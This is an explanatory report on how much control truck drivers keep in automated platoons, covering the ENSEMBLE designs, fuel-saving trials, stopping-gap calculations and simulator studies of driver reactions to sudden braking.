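# Driver override in truck platooning: how much control should drivers keep?

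## What is a truck platoon, and what control does a driver give up by joining one?

A truck platoon is two or more trucks that drive close behind one another and share data over a direct radio link. Automation uses that data to control the trucks' speed and, in some designs, their steering. The first truck is called the lead truck, and the rest are following trucks. Manufacturers and research groups have run platoons on test tracks and public roads in Europe, Asia and the United States, mainly because a truck close behind another meets less air resistance and burns less fuel.

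The short gap that saves fuel also makes it hard for the driver of a following truck to take over when they see danger. The trailer ahead blocks most of the view, and the truck may cover the whole gap before the driver's foot reaches the brake. Switching off the automation does not help by itself, because the driver is then left in control at a distance that nobody could safely keep when driving manually. Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues (2018) therefore concluded in *Requirements Review from EU projects* that a platooning system cannot rely on the driver as its fallback, so the automation has to deal safely with failures and hazards. Yet most platoons so far have kept a driver in every cab, with working pedals and a steering wheel.

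Engineers measure how closely trucks follow each other in two ways. The gap is the distance to the truck ahead in metres. The time headway, which many platooning documents call the time gap, is the gap divided by the truck's speed, in seconds. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), a 15-metre gap is a headway of about 0.68 seconds. Headway is often more useful because it can be compared directly with a driver's reaction time.

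### How a platoon forms, travels and ends

ENSEMBLE was an EU-funded project in which Europe's large truck makers tried to agree on one platooning system that would work across brands. Its *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (2022) divides the life of a platoon into formation, engaging, platooning and disengaging. In formation, an online service matches trucks, sometimes days ahead, and proposes where they should meet, what order they should drive in and where they should separate. Trucks that meet by chance can skip this stage.

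Joining begins when the truck behind sends a request by radio. Its system must first confirm that the truck answering is directly in front, not in the next lane. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) describes the check. The system uses the other truck's satellite position and length, sent by radio, to calculate how far away its tail should be, and compares the result with the distance measured by its own sensors. If the two agree to within about five metres, the trucks connect and the rear one closes up. If a vehicle in an adjacent lane is almost level with the truck in front, the system waits.

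Once the platoon is under way, radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. Radar works without the other vehicle sending any data, but it can detect braking only after that vehicle has begun to slow. Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), the direct radio link, transmits the braking demand, which is the deceleration the driver or control system has just requested. Mascalchi and colleagues describe this as the earliest available sign of a change of speed. In ENSEMBLE's design, each truck sent such data every 50 milliseconds.

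Ordinary adaptive cruise control holds a set distance using the truck's own sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio data from the platoon, so a following truck can start braking almost together with the one in front. The truck still needs radar to keep clear of cars that cut in, because they have no platoon radio. The controller also has to damp disturbances as they pass down the line, a property known as string stability. Without it, light braking at the front could become hard braking at the back.

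To leave, a truck normally signals its departure by radio, widens the gap if necessary, and then cuts the link. Any trucks behind it can continue as their own platoon.

### Three arrangements of drivers

The usual scale for driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) placed the platooning systems then on the road at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 1 the system controls speed and the driver steers. At Level 2 the system also steers, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the driver can stop supervising, but the system can still request a takeover. A Level 4 system handles its own failures within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and traffic it was designed for.

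The scale describes one vehicle at a time, so it doesn't suit a platoon well. A platoon uses one of three arrangements, which determines what a person in a following truck controls.

| In the following truck | Follower steers | Follower only supervises | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest SAE level | 1 | 2 | 4, but only within the platoon |
| Speed and gap | Automation, at a gap the driver selects | Automation | Automation |
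| Steering | Driver | Automation | Automation |
| Lane changes | Driver | Driver | Lead driver decides; automation checks and carries out |
| Route | Driver | Driver | Lead driver |
| Watching for hazards | Driver | Driver | Automation |

ENSEMBLE's "Platooning Support Function" is an example of the first arrangement. Mascalchi and colleagues call it "basically a connected ACC" and expected drivers to notice little difference from ordinary adaptive cruise control. The driver steers, can adjust the gap where the truck offers a choice, and can switch the function off at any time. The driver also turns platooning on, but ENSEMBLE had the software decide whether to accept particular partners, without asking the driver to confirm.

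When the truck also has automatic lane centring, which ENSEMBLE allowed as an option, the following driver becomes a supervisor. Calvert and colleagues observe that following drivers have little or no direct control in normal running, yet must monitor their trucks so that they can take control back. The driver still formally chooses the lane but has little choice in practice, because changing lanes when the truck ahead does not means leaving the platoon.

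In ENSEMBLE's "Platooning Autonomous Function", the following trucks have no driver, and the project describes the lead driver as driving a "long truck". The lead driver picks the route and obeys the traffic rules on behalf of the whole platoon. If the lead driver wants to change lane, the automation in each following truck assesses whether that truck can change lane too. A following truck's system can also request a lane change, which the lead driver may accept or refuse. The automation in each following truck detects obstacles and keeps a safe following distance, so the lead driver is not responsible for the safety of the entire platoon.

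Under this arrangement, a following truck may still have someone in the cab. Mascalchi and colleagues treat that person as an occupant with no driving duties, who can take back the wheel only by requesting to leave the platoon. Only the last truck may leave, presumably because a departure from the middle would cut off a driverless truck from its leader. That truck may be unable to drive on alone. ENSEMBLE expected that a split could force it into a safe state, which might mean stopping in a parking area, on the hard shoulder or in the lane.

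### What the driver gives up at each level of control

Calvert and colleagues describe these losses using three levels of control that the psychologist John Michon set out in 1985. Strategic control is deciding where to go, which roads to take and whether to platoon at all. Tactical control covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, changing lane or dropping back. Operational control is working the pedals and steering wheel from moment to moment.

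A following driver who still steers gives up control of speed, which is roughly half of the operational level. At the tactical level, this driver still chooses the lane and can request a longer gap, which the automation then produces. The driver also keeps strategic control, except for any influence a matching service has over where trucks meet and part. A following driver who only supervises gives up all operational control while the system runs, but keeps tactical and strategic control. If the following trucks are driverless, nobody in them has control at any level, and the lead driver gains tactical and strategic control over them.

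On Calvert and colleagues' reading of Michon, people lose control of a vehicle only when it no longer responds to any of their plans, manoeuvres or operations. A supervising driver who can still decide to leave at the next junction passes this generous test. In an emergency, though, only operational control works fast enough to matter, and platooning removes that first.

The two groups also disagree about who holds operational control. Calvert and colleagues assign it to the lead truck, because its movements directly influence those of the truck behind. Mascalchi and colleagues write that drivers using the Support Function have no special roles as leaders or followers, and that each is in charge of the operational and tactical tasks in their own truck. They differ partly because Calvert and colleagues describe what makes a following truck speed up or slow down, while Mascalchi and colleagues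 allocate duties. Both accounts can be true of the same truck, in which case its driver is responsible for braking that the driver ahead started.

(ENSEMBLE also uses "strategic", "tactical" and "operational" for layers of its software. Its tactical layer, for instance, coordinates joining and leaving. Those layers are parts of a machine, whereas Michon's levels describe what a driver does.)

### Why ENSEMBLE separated supported from autonomous platooning

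Before the two functions described above, ENSEMBLE had a design called Platooning Level A, which combined a headway of 0.8 seconds with a driver who remained responsible and served as the backup if something failed. A preliminary safety analysis put the design in ASIL D, the most demanding risk class in the ISO 26262 standard for vehicle electronics. According to Mascalchi and colleagues, drivers would grow used to letting the system handle speed, and their average reaction time to a malfunction such as a loss of braking might then rise above two seconds. At 80 km/h a truck travels about 44 metres in two seconds, more than twice the planned gap of about 18 metres.

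The partners therefore split the design in two. In the Support Function, the driver stays responsible, and the minimum headway increases to between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds depending on the brand, or 31 to 36 metres at 80 km/h. The system may not brake harder than 3.5 m/s² until it has completed a collision warning, partly to stop drivers from depending on the system. Radio data allows the warning to start before the truck's own sensors register any change in the vehicle ahead.

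The Autonomous Function keeps the gaps between trucks short without a human backup. ENSEMBLE gives its headway as roughly 0.3 to 1.2 seconds in dry weather in one place and a minimum of 0.5 seconds in another. Mascalchi and colleagues use 0.3 seconds, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. Any headway under 1.2 seconds would depend on a reliable estimate of how hard each truck can brake at that moment, which they identify as an important unsolved problem.

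ENSEMBLE tested the Support Function on trucks but only designed the Autonomous Function on paper. Trucks of all seven participating brands ran the Support Function together at a Spanish proving ground in September 2021, and CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on the EU's research portal, records a demonstration under real-world conditions. ENSEMBLE explained in 2022 that some of the automation the Autonomous Function needed was not ready, although trials in Japan had already run following trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. That judgement is now dated, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports two trucks without cabs hauling freight between a logistics company's sites. However, these trucks drive singly, so they do not show whether one truck can safely follow another at 0.3 seconds.

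ENSEMBLE's split leaves out the combination of a short gap and a driver who remains responsible. The two-second figure explains why a group of truck makers that wanted early deployment avoided this combination, but it came from a hazard analysis rather than a trial with drivers, so it does not prove that the combination is unworkable. Other platoons have used it, and the effect of a driver's intervention matters most in those.

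### Override, disengagement and dissolving the platoon

Override, disengagement and dissolving the platoon are easy to confuse. An override is a driver's input, by pedal, steering wheel or switch, that replaces the automation's command. Disengagement happens when the automation stops controlling the truck, whether the driver or the system starts it. Dissolving the platoon means widening the gaps between trucks to a distance a human can manage, then ending the link.

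Any of these can happen without the others. With ordinary cruise control, a driver who presses the accelerator usually overrides the system only until they release the pedal, when the automation resumes. A fault can disengage the automation without any driver input. When a car cuts in, ENSEMBLE's system falls back from platooning control to ordinary adaptive cruise control, but the truck remains a connected member of the platoon.

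The documents do not use terms consistently. For Mascalchi and colleagues, "disengaging" means widening the gap, and it is complete only when the gap is large enough, for example 1.5 seconds. They say a platoon dissolves when all its trucks do this at once. By their definition, a truck whose automation has just shut down 15 metres behind another has not yet disengaged, although most people would say it had. Its driver is now driving without automation at a headway of 0.68 seconds.

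Widening that gap takes time. To get from 15 metres to 33 metres, which is 1.5 seconds at 80 km/h, the truck must fall back 18 metres. Mascalchi and colleagues limit the speed difference during a planned widening to 10 km/h to avoid disturbing the traffic behind. At that rate, falling back 18 metres takes more than six seconds, plus the time needed to slow down. A driver can brake harder, but that would surprise whoever is following. A driver who switched the system off at 15 metres would therefore take over the truck before having room to control it. In the Support Function, the trucks already travel at a distance meant for human drivers, so Mascalchi and colleagues let the driver switch off at any moment and don't require the gap to widen before the link ends.

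## What fuel and safety benefits does close following bring, and how far do they depend on the gap?

Trucks in a platoon use less fuel the closer they follow, but they keep much of the saving at somewhat wider gaps. In the most extensive track tests, trucks 1.5 seconds apart saved about 70% as much fuel as they did at 0.6 seconds. Savings on public roads were far smaller, mainly because the trucks repeatedly had to separate. The main safety benefit is faster braking, which does not require a short gap.

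### How close following reduces drag

At motorway speed, a truck burns much of its fuel pushing through the air. McAuliffe, Lammert and colleagues (2018), in *Influences on Energy Savings of Heavy Trucks Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, describe two ways a neighbouring truck reduces this drag. The first is through its wake, where the air it pulls along means the next truck meets less wind on its front. They still measured this effect at 87 metres.

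The second effect helps the truck in front. Air piles up against the nose of the following truck, and the raised pressure pushes on the back of the trailer ahead. This push fades out at a gap of about 15 to 20 metres, so the lead truck saves fuel only at shorter gaps. A truck in the middle of a close platoon benefits from both effects.

Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) for Truck Platooning*, gave a high early estimate of the potential fuel saving, 20% to 25%. Earlier California tests had run trucks only 3 to 6 metres apart, but Nowakowski and colleagues thought gaps this short would probably need dedicated truck lanes and automated steering, because the following driver could see so little of the road.

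### What the track tests measured

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested two trucks on an oval track in Texas, driving them 6 to 23 metres apart at 89 to 113 km/h and weighing their fuel tanks before and after each run (Lammert, Duran and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Platooning on Fuel Consumption of Class 8 Vehicles*). When each truck weighed 29.5 tonnes, the lead truck saved up to 5.3% of its fuel and the following truck up to 9.7%. The largest combined saving was 6.4%, at 9 metres and 89 km/h. At a truck weight of about 36 tonnes, the following truck's saving at 15 metres fell from roughly 9% to 6.7%, because a heavier truck spends a larger share of its fuel on rolling resistance.

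Engine cooling reduced the fuel savings in some of the close runs. The truck ahead blocks air from the follower's radiator, so at some short gaps the follower's cooling fan, which draws power from the engine, ran up to 19% of the time. The following truck used 8.4% to 9.7% less fuel in runs without the fan, but saved as little as 2.8% when the fan ran.

California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, then worked with NREL and Canadian partners to test a three-truck platoon on a track in Quebec in 2016 and 2017. The trucks weighed 29.5 tonnes each and travelled at 105 km/h. The table gives the 2017 fuel savings that McAuliffe and colleagues report, each compared with the same truck driving alone.

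| Gap | Headway | Lead truck | Middle truck | Last truck | Whole platoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.14 s | 9.6% | 17.2% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| 9 m | 0.31 s | 5.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 10.5% |
| 12 m | 0.41 s | 3.3% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| 17 m | 0.6 s | 1.2% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 35 m | 1.2 s | about 0 | 7.9% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| 44 m | 1.5 s | about 0 | 7.1% | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| 87 m | 3.0 s | about 0 | 5.7% | 7.8% | 4.5% |

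The lead truck's 1.2% saving at 17 metres is within the margin of error. Most of the extra saving at very short gaps goes to the lead and middle trucks. The last truck saves most at 12 to 17 metres and slightly less at shorter gaps. Its fan never came on in these tests, so lost cooling cannot fully explain the dip. One suggested explanation is that the wake moves from side to side, but McAuliffe and colleagues consider the cause unknown.

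Fuel savings also depend on how well the trucks line up. In *Impact of Lateral Alignment on the Energy Savings of a Truck Platoon*, a 2020 NREL paper, driving the following truck up to 1.3 metres to one side cut the saving by as much as 4 percentage points. Two trucks 2.6 metres wide can be only about 1.1 metres out of line if both stay inside a standard American lane, so this is close to a worst case. Still, a driver who steers and moves over to see past the trailer ahead will probably save less fuel.

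### Why the savings shrank on public roads

From August to December 2018, the truck maker MAN and the logistics company DB Schenker ran a two-truck platoon on the A9 motorway between Munich and Nuremberg, first with dummy loads and then with real freight. The trucks drove at 80 km/h, about 15 metres apart. Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI* (2019) reports fuel savings of 3% to 4% for the following truck and about 1.3% for the lead truck.

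Part of the shortfall came from the permit, which required the drivers to dissolve the platoon at motorway interchanges, before roadworks, in dense traffic and on gradients above 4%. On a typical 145-kilometre trip, they drove only 73 kilometres in platoon. They made four planned separations per trip, and radio problems caused two more. Each separation used about 0.1 litres of extra fuel, so six used about 0.6 litres. That is more than 2% of what a truck burning 35 litres per 100 km would need for those 73 kilometres.

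The reference truck used satellite-guided cruise control, which saves fuel by coasting where the terrain allows. The platoon could not use this system because it drove at a fixed speed. The trial therefore measured what platooning added for an operator who already had other fuel-saving equipment, which is less than the full effect of reduced drag.

The fuel saving in Britain was lower still. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) describes a platoon of three DAF trucks on the M5 and M6 motorways, with the main road trials from September 2021 to March 2022. At a headway of 0.8 seconds, or 19 metres, the platoon saved 0.5%, and statistical modelling found no significant difference from trucks using ordinary adaptive cruise control. The project's safety case ruled out platooning past about nine in ten junctions, so the trucks spent only 53.5% of their driving time in platoon and burned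 extra fuel each time they closed up again. National Highways estimated that uninterrupted platooning would have saved 4.1%.

HelmUK's 0.5% and the track figures answer different questions. On the track, the comparison was with a truck driving alone. HelmUK compared its platoon with the same trucks following each other on cruise control, typically 1.6 seconds apart, where they were already in one another's wake. Going from 38 metres to 19 metres on the Quebec track would have saved a little under 2%, so even perfect conditions left much less to gain than the headline track results implied. (HelmUK's 4.1% is about twice that. The trucks, loads and speeds differed, and any of these might account for it.)

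Ordinary disturbances seem to reduce fuel savings less than forced separations do. When McAuliffe and colleagues had a car cut in every 3.2 kilometres, with the trucks 35 metres apart, the platoon's overall saving hardly changed. Repeatedly varying the speed between 89 and 105 km/h reduced it by 1 to 2 percentage points. Some features of a test track even reduce the savings. Half of the Quebec track was curved, and at gaps above 10 metres the following trucks saved 2 to 5 percentage points more on the straights than on the bends.

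More recent work has added little to these measurements. *On-Road Investigation of Energy Saving Opportunity for Autonomous Light-Duty Vehicles* (2025) measured the effect of following on real roads, but with light vehicles. *Electric Truck Platooning with Charging Consideration and Leader Swapping* (2025) relies on figures from 2020 and 2021 that put savings at up to 10% for following trucks and 4.5% for lead trucks. Electric trucks would also benefit from lower drag, and regenerative braking should recover some of the energy that a diesel truck loses by separating and rejoining, but the combined effect needs to be measured.

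### The fuel price of a longer gap

Suppose that a truck drives 100,000 km a year in a three-truck platoon, taking each position equally often, and that it would burn 35 litres per 100 km on its own. Alone, it would use 35,000 litres a year. The Quebec percentages then give these savings:

| Headway | Gap at 105 km/h | Saving | Fuel saved per truck per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 9 m | 10.5% | 3,675 litres |
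| 0.6 s | 17 m | 8.0% | 2,800 litres |
| 1.5 s | 44 m | 5.7% | about 2,000 litres |

Widening the headway from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds uses about 800 more litres of diesel a year, or €1,200 at €1.50 a litre, and gives the driver another 0.9 seconds and 26 metres. Given the margins of error in the track results, the extra fuel could be anywhere from roughly 300 to 1,300 litres. It would also be lower in practice, because no truck platoons all year. At HelmUK's platooning share of 53.5%, it would be about 430 litres.

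The 1.5-second row is close to ENSEMBLE's headway for drivers who remain responsible, and the 0.3-second row matches its shortest headway for driverless followers. The two rows differ by nearly 1,700 litres of fuel a year, which is the most that removing the driver from control could save by this calculation.

The example leaves out cars cutting in between the trucks. On the A9, this happened more often at a gap of 21 metres than at 15 metres, and the drivers came to prefer the shorter gap for that reason. One said he would go down to 12 metres.

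### Why Daimler stepped back

Daimler Trucks announced in January 2019 that it was reassessing platooning. After several years of tests in the United States, it said that fuel savings were smaller than expected even in perfect conditions, and shrank further whenever trucks separated and had to accelerate to reconnect. It saw no business case for platooning new, highly aerodynamic trucks on long American routes. The company shifted its effort to Level 4 trucks and said it would invest €500 million in them.

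Both European road trials support Daimler on the cost of reconnecting, but they differ on how many trips could use platooning. DB Schenker calculated that nearly 40% of the kilometres in its general-cargo network were suitable, because several trucks often leave for the same terminal on the same day. The British operators whom National Highways consulted were less keen. Large fleets wanted a saving of at least 2%, and rearranging departures had its own costs. Because the lead truck gains so little, rival companies would also have to agree on who leads or share the savings.

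Where the law allows it, pulling two full-length trailers with one tractor is a simpler way to save fuel than platooning. McAuliffe and colleagues found that this combination used 28% less fuel than two separate trucks, four times the saving of their best two-truck platoon.

Platooning systems were still not on sale when HelmUK ended in 2022. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) stopped a planned deployment project after long delays. Caltrans' *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2024) reports that adding control functions to modern trucks has become much harder because so much of their electronics is proprietary.

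Commercial interest has since moved to autonomous trucks that don't need to follow another truck. An operator saves far more by not paying a driver than by cutting a few per cent from its fuel bill. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) reports that autonomous Volvo trucks are delivering freight to customers' sites, and its *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) covers an agreement for 75 trucks ahead of a planned driverless launch on highways.

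### What the safety claim covers

The safety claim for platooning is only that when the truck ahead brakes, the following truck starts to brake sooner than a human driver could make it. A driver in the A9 trial said that by the time he saw the brake lights ahead, the following truck had already reacted, and that he could not even have lifted his foot off the accelerator in that time. Deutsche Bahn says following too closely is the most common cause of truck crashes in Germany, so the system addresses a real problem.

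Radio-linked braking responds faster, but the faster response has to make up for the shorter gap before it can add any safety. National Highways therefore claims only that trucks 0.5 to 1.0 seconds apart can be made as safe as trucks at the recommended 2 seconds. It mainly recommended using the same braking at gaps of 1.4 seconds or more, where the faster response is a clear gain.

The claim also applies only when the truck ahead brakes for the hazard. Nowakowski and colleagues point out that a lead driver cannot simply swerve around a stopped car, because the drivers behind would see the car too late.

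These findings are not evidence about crash rates. HelmUK relied on substitutes such as harsh braking. The team reviewed more than 4,000 events, escalated four, and judged the trucks safer overall when platooning. Cooperative braking reduced the risk of a collision on a few occasions, but some activations could have endangered vehicles behind.

The trials covered too little distance to show more about safety. The German trucks drove 35,000 km and the British ones over 19,000 km, not all of it in platoon. Even if all of it counted as platooning and neither trial had a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 18,000 km by the usual statistical rule for zero events. That is five a year for a truck that drives 100,000 km. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2023), in *Final evaluation report on vehicle data*, evaluate a Dutch trial, and *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian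 Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023) describes a Canadian one, but comparing crash rates would take many millions of kilometres.

In the A9 trial, drivers had to override the system about 0.5 times per 1,000 km, which would be 17 or 18 times over the whole distance. On a quarter of the trips, drivers kept following too closely after the platoon had dissolved, taking 12 minutes on average to return to the legal gap of 50 metres.

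### Merging and overtaking

According to Deutsche Bahn, platooning shortens a column of three trucks from 155 metres to 80. That frees road space but closes the gaps that a car joining from a slip road might use.

Researchers disagree about how large a gap merging traffic needs. Nowakowski and colleagues thought that 17.5 metres left enough room for other vehicles to merge across the line of trucks. HelmUK's safety case rejected 19 metres at most junctions, and it did not rely on drivers to widen the gap, because by the time they could decide to do so, it would usually be too late. HelmUK's judgement carries more weight here because it came from assessing particular junctions on a busy route. The trial found no added risk at the junctions the safety case approved.

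In *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024), FHWA studied car drivers through a survey, a laboratory study of warning signs and two driving-simulator experiments in which people joined and left a highway near platoons. The second simulator experiment used platoons of two or three trucks, with headways of 0.6, 0.9 or 1.2 seconds according to FHWA's *Effects of Signing and Configuration of Partially Automated Truck Platooning* (2024). Experiments like these can show how drivers choose to merge, but not how often a real merge would end in a crash.

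On a two-lane road, the danger comes from overtaking. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 10 seconds to pass one truck travelling at 80 km/h, and nearly 22 seconds to pass an 80-metre platoon at the same speed, allowing 20 metres to spare at each end. If an oncoming car is also doing 100 km/h, the driver needs about 1.2 kilometres of clear road to pass the platoon, compared with less than 600 metres for the single truck.

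Song, Freyre and Soe (2026), in *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning with Existing Infrastructure*, modelled such manoeuvres and simulated traffic on US Highway 287. They concluded that long platoons can operate safely on multilane highways, but that two-lane roads need strict limits on the number of trucks, depending on the bends, hills and oncoming traffic. A slightly wider gap would make the problem worse, because it lengthens the platoon without giving the car room to pull in. Song and colleagues therefore designed a controller that opens a full-sized gap when a car needs one. In one of their simulations the manoeuvre took about 31 seconds, longer than the car in the example above would need to pass the whole platoon.

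## Can a driver prevent a crash at platooning distances?

A driver following at 15 metres almost certainly cannot prevent a crash if the truck ahead brakes hard and the automation does not respond. At 80 km/h, the brakes may have to come on within about 0.3 seconds. Drivers have a better chance against a slowly developing hazard that the system cannot recognise, such as smoke from a trailer, if they can see it.

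### The gap that hard braking requires

Suppose that two trucks are travelling at the same speed when the lead truck brakes to a stop. The following truck continues at full speed until its automation or its driver reacts, then brakes to a stop as well. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must be at least:

g = v × t + v²/(2F) − v²/(2L)

Here g is the required gap in metres, v is the speed of both trucks in metres per second, and t is the delay in seconds before the following truck starts to brake after the lead truck does. F and L are the decelerations of the following and lead trucks in m/s². A deceleration of 5 m/s² slows a truck by 18 km/h every second.

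The first term is the distance the following truck covers before it brakes. The second is the distance it covers while braking, since a truck that brakes steadily at F stops in v/F seconds at an average speed of v/2. The third is the lead truck's braking distance, calculated the same way.

The formula assumes that the lead truck brakes at least as hard as the one behind. The following truck is then always moving at least as fast as the lead truck, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) gives a formal version for trucks that may start at different speeds.

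A truck at 80 km/h travels 22.2 metres per second. If the lead truck brakes at 6 m/s² and the following truck at 5 m/s², the following truck needs 8.23 metres more to stop. An automated system that reacts in 0.2 seconds adds 4.44 metres, for a total of about 12.7 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds adds 33.3 metres, for a total of about 41.6 metres.

With a 15-metre gap, the truck must start braking within less than 7 metres to avoid a crash, and it covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. In this example, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to start braking would hit the truck ahead at a closing speed of about 36 km/h, compared with about 48 km/h without any braking. The driver would make the crash less severe but would not prevent it.

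The 41.6 metres is also more than the 31 to 36 metres that ENSEMBLE chose for drivers who remain responsible. At ENSEMBLE's distances, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds without help from the automation could stop in time only if the two trucks braked about equally well. Even this cautious version of platooning therefore depends on the automation to start braking first.

### Why unequal brakes matter

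If both trucks brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and only the delay matters. In *Guaranteeing safety for heavy duty vehicle platooning*, Alam, Gattami and colleagues (2014) calculated the smallest safe gap between two trucks, assuming that the lead truck does whatever is most likely to cause a collision. They checked the results with Scania trucks on a test site. For two identical trucks under automatic control at the legal limit on Swedish highways, the smallest safe gap was 1.2 metres, which a truck covers in about 0.05 seconds.

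Trucks differ in how hard they can brake. Mascalchi and colleagues put a truck's maximum braking at about 8 m/s², while European inspection rules require only about 5 m/s². They simulated emergency stops from 90 km/h with a radio delay of 0.2 seconds. Two trucks that could both brake at 8 m/s² needed a headway of 0.3 seconds. The required headway rose to 0.8 seconds if the following truck could brake at only 6 m/s², and to 1.2 seconds at 5 m/s².

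The table applies the formula to several pairs of trucks at 80 km/h.

| Lead truck and following truck | Extra stopping distance of the follower | Gap needed with a 0.2 s delay | Gap needed with a 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake at 6 m/s² | 0 m | 4.4 m | 33.3 m |
| 6 and 5 m/s² | 8.2 m | 12.7 m | 41.6 m |
| The same pair after both lose 30% of their braking on a wet road | 11.8 m | 16.2 m | 45.1 m |
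| 8 and 5 m/s² | 18.5 m | 23.0 m | 51.9 m |
| Wet road, best-rated tyres in front and poorly rated tyres behind | up to 25 m | 29.4 m | 58.3 m |

Most of the required gap comes from the delay for a human driver, but from the difference in braking for the automation. A faster radio link would therefore help little, since cutting the delay to zero in the second row would shorten the gap by only 4.4 metres.

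A heavy load increases a truck's stopping distance when the brakes, rather than the tyres, limit how hard it can slow down. The worst arrangement is therefore a lightly loaded truck in front of a fully loaded one. The trucks in Britain's HelmUK trial measured their axle loads, and National Highways describes a "Brake Performance Estimator" that adjusted the gap accordingly.

Worn or overheated brakes also weaken a truck's braking. Close following can contribute to overheating, because the reduced airflow that saves fuel may cool the following truck's brakes less. *Characterizing Minimum Admissible Separation Distances in Heavy Duty Vehicle Platoons*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper, points out that slopes matter too. A 4% downhill gradient reduces each truck's deceleration by about 0.4 m/s², which raises the 12.7 metres in the example to about 14.

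A wet road is most dangerous when it affects the two trucks differently. Mascalchi and colleagues cite the tyre maker Goodyear's estimate that a 40-tonne truck stops up to 25 metres sooner from 80 km/h on tyres with the best wet-grip rating than on tyres rated F. Both kinds of tyre may be legal and look much the same. ENSEMBLE therefore suggested allowing only the top one or two tyre classes in driverless platoons.

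One remedy is to put the truck with the longest stopping distance in front and the one with the shortest at the back, as *Analysis of Variability in Heavy Truck Braking Systems* (2021) from FMCSA, the US truck safety regulator, recommends. If the trucks in the example swap places, the automation needs a gap of only about 0.6 metres. The formula doesn't apply to this order, because the trucks are closest together before they stop. A driver with a 1.5-second delay would still need about 25 metres, so 15 metres is not safe for a human even with the trucks in the best order.

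Choosing the order requires knowing how well each truck brakes, which varies from one stop to the next. FMCSA analysed more than 800 tests and found that the stopping distance of a tractor and trailer could vary by tens of feet even in controlled conditions. The trailers in those tests had no working brakes, so the result may not apply to normal trucks.

Another remedy is to limit every truck in the platoon to the braking rate of the one with the weakest brakes. In the example, the lead truck would then brake at 5 m/s² instead of 6, and the following truck would need a gap of only 4.4 metres. But the lead truck would need 8.2 more metres to stop, which could be enough to make it hit whatever it was braking for.

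Both remedies need a reliable estimate of how hard each truck can brake, a problem ENSEMBLE left unsolved. The available grip becomes clear only when the tyres reach their limit, and by then the truck is already in an emergency stop. Smooth following does not guarantee that the trucks will avoid a collision. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes string stability from freedom from collisions, and identifies differences in brakes and tyre grip as the critical safety limit in practice. A following driver knows even less than the system about how hard the truck ahead can brake.

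### What happened when drivers faced sudden braking

The closest experiment on sudden braking used cars in a driving simulator. In FHWA's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017), 49 drivers each travelled in a line of cars at 113 km/h, in a lane separated from other traffic by barriers. Some used CACC at a headway of 1.1 seconds, or 34 metres. A control group tried to keep the same gap without cruise control, with the help of a display.

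After more than half an hour, another vehicle entered the lane ahead of the line and overturned, out of the participant's sight. The first car in the line braked at 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². CACC sounded a series of beeps and braked at up to 0.4 g, and the driver had to supply the rest. Five of the 11 control drivers hit the car ahead, compared with one of the 13 CACC drivers. (A later chapter of the same study gives the second figure as one of 12, but both of the results tables have 13.)

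FHWA reports that the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.02), but the usual two-sided version of its test gives a p-value of about 0.06 on the published counts. This experiment alone is therefore weaker evidence than FHWA suggests.

The CACC drivers did not brake sooner than the control drivers. FHWA attributes the CACC drivers' advantage to automatic braking, which started before they reacted. The one CACC driver who crashed never touched the brake.

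The two groups differed in more than automatic braking. The CACC drivers also had an alarm, while the control drivers spent more time looking at their gap display. The control drivers had little warning, because the car ahead slowed at 0.4 g for almost two seconds before its brake lights came on. By then the gap had shrunk from 34 metres to about 27. A steering fault in the simulator added to both groups' workload.

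FHWA therefore ran a second experiment with 112 new drivers and no gap display. It tested the alarm and the automatic braking separately, and gave the control group ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which braked at only 0.2 g.

| Equipment | Drivers who crashed, out of 28 | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | 15 | 2.4 s |
| CACC with alarm only | 15 | 1.9 s |
| CACC with automatic braking only | 14 | 3.0 s |
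| CACC with both | 4 | 2.6 s |

FHWA measured these times from the moment the first car braked. Drivers with only an alarm reacted fastest but crashed as often as those with ACC. Those with only automatic braking were the slowest, and three of them never reacted. FHWA suggests that they felt the car braking and trusted it for too long. The alarm and automatic braking worked well only together, because the braking gave drivers time to react and the alarm prompted them to do so.

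This is good evidence that a driver can help when the automation brakes early but not hard enough. The same applies to trucks. Suppose the following truck in the earlier example brakes automatically after 0.2 seconds, but only at 3.5 m/s². It needs a gap of about 34 metres if the driver does nothing, or about 20 metres if the driver raises the braking to 5 m/s² after 1.5 seconds. If the automation can brake at 5 m/s² by itself, the driver adds nothing, and the truck needs only 12.7 metres.

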